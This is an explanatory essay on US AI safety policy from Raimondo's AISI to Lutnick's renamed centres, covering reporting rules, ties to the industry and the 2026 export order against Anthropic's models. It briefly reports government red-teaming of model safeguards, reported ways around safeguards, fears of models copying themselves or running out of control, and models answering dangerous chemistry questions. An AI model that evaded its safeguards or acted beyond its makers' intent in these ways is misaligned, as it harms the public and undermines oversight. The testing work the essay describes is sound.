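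China was not a member of the network. Raimondo had said at Bletchley Park that AI safety would need "the commitment of every country", but by May 2024 she wanted the rules written by "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The network's membership reflected her later view, which made agreement easier but left out the main rival to the American developers. On the day the network first met, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1.

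AISI also formed a US government taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its founding members came from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They would jointly test whether AI models could help with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attacks, among other dangers. AISI was too small to employ specialists in all of these areas, so it made sense to borrow them. TRAINS has lasted, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

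### Lutnick removes "safety" from the name

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

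This was a weak criticism of AISI, because the institute's guidance was voluntary, its agreements were not binding, and Lutnick gave no example of anything it had censored or regulated. His argument for making CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks" was better, since an office with so little money cannot test for everything.

Much of the work stayed the same. The table compares the institute's plans under Raimondo with the functions Lutnick listed for CAISI:

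| Function | AISI under Raimondo | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreements with developers | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary guidance and standards | Yes | Yes |
| Joint work with other federal agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on detecting AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Research into how models work internally | Yes | Not listed |
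| Building a network of safety institutes | Yes | Not listed |
| Assessing rival countries' AI systems | Not listed | Yes |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation | Not listed | Yes |

The most important omission was the second danger Raimondo had named at Bletchley Park, that AI systems might not behave as their makers intend. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which mostly involve people misusing AI. He did ask CAISI to look for covert malicious behaviour, but in the systems of America's adversaries. The omission now looks like a mistake. By November 2026, reports of out-of-control AI agents were mounting, and ABC News described growing public anxiety about them.

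The two companies that signed agreements under Raimondo continued to work with CAISI. OpenAI described joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse, and said the work had led to security improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that US and UK government testers had looked for weaknesses in the company's defences before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but their accounts describe more practical results than the institute had published by the time Raimondo left.

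### The institute in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been running the centre as acting director.

By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the change came after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

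It is still producing tests. It worked with the company Scale AI to develop 600 chemistry questions, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes. The answer to each question could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised the possible danger. The partnership dates from February 2025, but Scale said the idea came from its discussions with the original institute.

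However, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publication was one of the few ways the institute could put pressure on a company whose model did badly. Officials have also asked staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

Critics of that arrangement fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts, which is close to the case for putting the institute in NIST. Others think being nearer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more influence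 and money.

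## Why did she say the institute was not a regulator, and how close was she to AI companies?

Raimondo said AISI was not a regulator because it had no power to regulate, and probably also because she wanted AI companies to keep cooperating with it. She got on well with those companies, and some Democrats thought she was too close to them. She compelled the developers of the most powerful models to report what they were doing, but did not compel them to do anything else.

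### The San Francisco speech

Raimondo gave the opening speech at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on 20 November 2024. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, the prepared text of that speech, describes the institute as "not a regulator, but rather a body of scientific excellence". She was referring only to AISI, as her department does regulate through BIS.

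She spent much of the speech warning about AI, saying it could "replace the human mind" and that some experts feared it could lead to human extinction. She then said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released," which sounds very much like a regulator's standard.

AISI could not apply that standard, and had not tried to when it evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taken literally, Raimondo's rule would have kept every frontier model off the market, including the one whose testing she was celebrating. She probably meant it as a goal, since she also admitted that the science of testing was not yet "where we need to be".

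The timing may explain why she stressed that AISI did not regulate. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier and had vowed to undo Biden's AI policy, according to *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*, an Associated Press report in Arab News. His administration would find it easier to keep an office that issued no rules. The position also suited her record. She had cut 30% of Rhode Island's regulations as governor, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When making positive change, sometimes you ‘break things’* (2025).

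### Who could have kept an unsafe model off the market?

Six months before the speech, an NPR interviewer asked Raimondo whether the institute had any power to stop AI companies from doing things experts believed would be harmful. She replied, "Ultimately, Congress needs to act" (Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI regulation*). She said Commerce could work on the science and set standards, but fines or criminal penalties would need a law.

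She was right. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to keep unapproved drugs off the market, but no federal agency had equivalent power over general-purpose AI models. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misled customers about safety, but usually only once the product was on sale. Government buyers could refuse untested models, but only for their own use. BIS could control exports, but that power is poorly suited to a safety test meant to protect Americans too.

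In the same interview she promised more than the institute could deliver, saying it would test "all of the most sophisticated models before they're released". By the time she left office, it had published results from pre-release tests of only two models.

There is also some tension between her May interview, in which she said Congress needed to act, and her November speech, in which she recommended the institute's work partly as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". The two positions are compatible if she wanted a light law, but she didn't describe one on either occasion.

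### Does safety help innovation?

Raimondo told people who thought AISI would slow the industry down that it would do the opposite. Time quoted her spoken remarks: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." She called this a "virtuous cycle". Her prepared text lists avoiding regulation as a further benefit.

To support her claim that safety breeds trust, Raimondo would need evidence that people trust a model more after independent experts have tested it. Testing doesn't guarantee this. AISI found weak safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were a good reason to trust the model less. Such a test is still valuable, but it builds trust only if the developer fixes the problem and someone checks the fix.

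The claim that trust speeds adoption needs evidence that distrust keeps people from using AI. The claim is doubtful for ordinary consumers. ChatGPT became hugely popular in 2023, the same year that The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, noted that almost twice as many Americans were concerned about AI as were excited by it. The claim is stronger where mistakes could do serious harm. When BIS proposed new reporting rules for AI developers in 2024, it argued that unreliable models would be hard for the government to use in defence, where an accident could kill someone. Hospitals and air forces have much more reason than ordinary consumers to wait for test results.

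**Adoption leads to more innovation** because customers bring in money for research and show developers what doesn't work. This is the easiest step to accept, but it can work against safety. Raimondo warned in the speech about a "single-minded focus on speed and productivity". If having more customers means bigger rewards for whoever releases first, companies have more reason to cut their testing short.

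To support her claim that voluntary work averts burdensome regulation, Raimondo would have to show that legislators held back because companies were cooperating. Congress passed no general AI law while she was in office, but it hadn't passed one before AISI existed either. Later events don't support her claim. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). Cooper (2025) reported in *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* that members of Congress from both parties were pushing for more regulation when Trump tried to block state rules by executive order in December.

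Raimondo also told the San Francisco audience that industry had "pushed for and supported these safety institutes". Some of the industry had supported them. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements, and the Associated Press found technology trade groups mostly pleased with her approach. But support for voluntary testing did not extend to every later proposal. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, helped persuade Trump in May 2026 not to sign an order creating a government testing regime for advanced models.

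### The reports developers had to make

Raimondo's AI safety policy did have one compulsory part. Biden's 2023 AI executive order required her to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building, or planning to build, the most powerful models. By October, those companies had reported their safety test results, training plans and large computing clusters to the department.

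In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would have to report if it did either of these things:

- trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (1 followed by 26 zeros);
- acquired or built a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

These were very high thresholds. An Nvidia A100 chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would take about 320,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold. Running at its theoretical maximum, that cluster would need about eleven and a half days to carry out 10^26 operations. Real training runs are less efficient and take longer. The rule would have applied to a handful of large developers and cloud companies, but a start-up adapting someone else's model would have had nothing to report.

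The Federal Register (2024) lists the information that Biden's order told Commerce to collect about these models:

- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and the security around them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them;
- anything else relevant to the model's safety and reliability or to national security.

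BIS wanted to know, for example, whether tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Each report would cover the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had reported no changes seven times in a row. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

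The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about whether American industry can supply the national defence, so BIS had to present AI safety as a question about military suppliers. BIS argued that defence contractors were putting AI into aircraft and missile launchers, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, secure and open to misuse by enemies. This is a reasonable argument, but it only justified collecting information. If a company had reported that its model could help design a pathogen, the rule would not have let Raimondo stop the model's release.

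Raimondo presented the proposed reporting rule modestly, saying in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that it would "help us keep pace with new developments in AI technology". BIS took comments until 11 October, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in November. BIS had not finished the rule when Raimondo left office, and Trump revoked the order it was based on the same day.

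### Her dealings with AI companies

OpenAI's leaders showed Raimondo GPT-4 in February 2023, the month before its public release. She used it to write a speech and found the result "alarmingly close" to her own prose, according to Henshall's *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (2024).

That July, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect the models' weights and develop ways to identify AI-generated content. TIME partly credited Raimondo's leadership for these voluntary commitments. The commitments carried no government penalty for companies that broke them, but they established the principle that developers should let outsiders test their models, and AISI later relied on that principle.

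Technology executives praised her. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and one of her many advisers from the industry, told Henshall that she had put Commerce at the "very center" of the government's work on new technology. The American Prospect quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "Gina listens". An anonymous AI executive, pleased that Biden had given her so much of the work, compared her to the basketball star Steph Curry.

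In the Prospect article, Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, treated this praise as a warning sign. He also pointed out that Raimondo's husband had until recently worked for PathAI, which makes AI tools for pathology laboratories. She had agreed in January 2021 to seek an ethics waiver before working on anything that directly affected the company's finances. Commerce would not tell Burke whether the couple still held shares in PathAI. A spokesperson said that she complied with her ethics agreement and that the Senate had reviewed her finances before confirming her. Burke did not identify any decision she had made in PathAI's favour, and the company does not build frontier models.

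### Did she favour the industry?

The most serious criticism began before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021 Raimondo told a US Chamber of Commerce event that two proposed European laws would "disproportionately impact U.S.-based tech firms". One was the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought this contradicted Biden's policy of promoting competition. She sent Raimondo a list of questions, and wrote again in March after getting no answers (*Warren to Secretary Raimondo* (2022), from Elizabeth Warren's office).

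Raimondo eventually replied that she supported more competition, but that the administration opposed measures "specifically designed to target U.S.-based companies", according to The Intercept (2022). Elizabeth Warren called the delay inexcusable. In July 2022, she and Representative Pramila Jayapal complained that former Google and Amazon employees held important jobs at Commerce (*Warren, Jayapal Question Raimondo on Big Tech Revolving Door* (2022), from Warren's office).

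Raimondo had a decent defence on Europe. Axios' *Tech's favorite Biden official* (2022) noted that commerce secretaries have traditionally defended American companies against foreign rules, and that House members from both parties backed her. Her department said she supported the Digital Markets Act's goals. Craig Albright, an industry lobbyist, told Axios that she expected companies to work with her on bias in AI and added, "We're not getting a free pass." But some smaller American technology companies, led by Yelp, objected to her remarks, so she was not speaking for the whole industry. Her defence on Europe also does not excuse the months it took to answer a senator.

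Her calendar is harder to defend. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, counted 230 chief executives, other top executives and trade groups that she met or addressed, according to its entries for March to September 2021, more than one a day. He found hardly any meetings with union leaders or public interest groups. The Washington Post's *Intel, Apple CEOs topped Secretary Raimondo’s meeting lineup in 2021* (2023) counted at least eight meetings or calls with Intel's chief executive and seven with Apple's, more than she had with all but a few members of Congress.

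Commerce replied that her job was to hear from a broad range of people, and that she had won business and union support for Biden's programmes. This is a convincing explanation for her meetings with Intel, since she was trying to get chip factories built and Dayen himself expected her to talk to chipmakers, but it doesn't explain why she heard so little from everyone else. The logs also predate nearly all of her work on AI safety, so they show who could get a meeting with her but not what AI developers gained from meeting her.

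Her willingness to cost Nvidia billions of dollars in Chinese sales suggests that she did not do whatever technology companies wanted. But Nvidia sells chips, and the companies that build AI models lost much less from her export controls, which also made things harder for their Chinese competitors. She asked little of the model developers: voluntary tests, confidential reports and, in her last week, licences for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. Since she had little legal power to ask for more, it is difficult to tell how much of her leniency came from sympathy.

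### RAISE US

After leaving office, Raimondo became more doubtful that companies would restrain themselves. "No company will unilaterally slow down," she told McKinsey, and she named government regulation among the things that would have to "step in". She was talking about unemployment, which she thought could reach 10 to 15% if AI advanced at its current rate without help for workers. But the same logic applies to safety, because a company that holds back a model after a bad test result loses ground to one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for voluntary testing.

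In June 2026 Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers move into new jobs as AI changes the economy. She is its chief executive. It started with more than $500 million, and its main partners included Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune's *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026). Allen's *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (2026) reported that new backers including Google and Apple had brought the total to over $735 million by late October. The group has not disclosed individual gifts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from AI developers.

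She now depends on those companies for money, which is relevant when she talks about how governments should treat them. It doesn't show that she favoured them as secretary, since she launched the group 17 months after leaving office. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, sits on the group's advisory board, so labour is better represented there than it was in her 2021 calendar.

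Raimondo has less faith in the federal government than she used to. At Harvard in November 2026, she said she had "almost no confidence" that it would deal with AI's effect on jobs before a massive crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

### Commerce blocks two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department forced a frontier model off the market, which AISI never had the power to do. At the start of the month, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for companies and the government to cooperate on releasing such models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model with added cybersecurity safeguards. The Miami Herald reported, citing a person close to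 the company, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later, Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals everywhere, including many living in the United States. In response, Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Officials were worried about reported ways to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

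Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act, the same 2018 law that supported Raimondo's chip controls. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. This time it cited two powers:

- a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia;
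- a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which an export control expert told the Miami Herald the department had never used before.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was legally doubtful. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the code. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could argue that users might copy a model's abilities through distillation. But BIS does not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in America as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

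Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. On 18 June they asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capabilities, and whether he had skipped a required public process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from Liccardo's office). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

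The episode is some evidence against Raimondo's claim that voluntary work protects companies from heavy-handed government. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers since 2024 and still lost both models for more than two weeks. It is an imperfect test of the claim, because the Department of War had already labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected the administration of singling it out.

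Lutnick's order was far more forceful than anything Raimondo did to a model developer, but also much less predictable. He stopped a release by secret letter, without telling other developers what would get their own models blocked, whereas she asked companies to submit to tests they could ignore and published some of the results. Just Security's article argued that Commerce might have no alternative to such one-off orders unless the government would consider broader safety rules. Raimondo's closest precedent was the control on model weights in her abandoned diffusion rule, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. That control covered only the weights, so it would not have settled whether letting a foreigner type a question into Fable 5 is an export.
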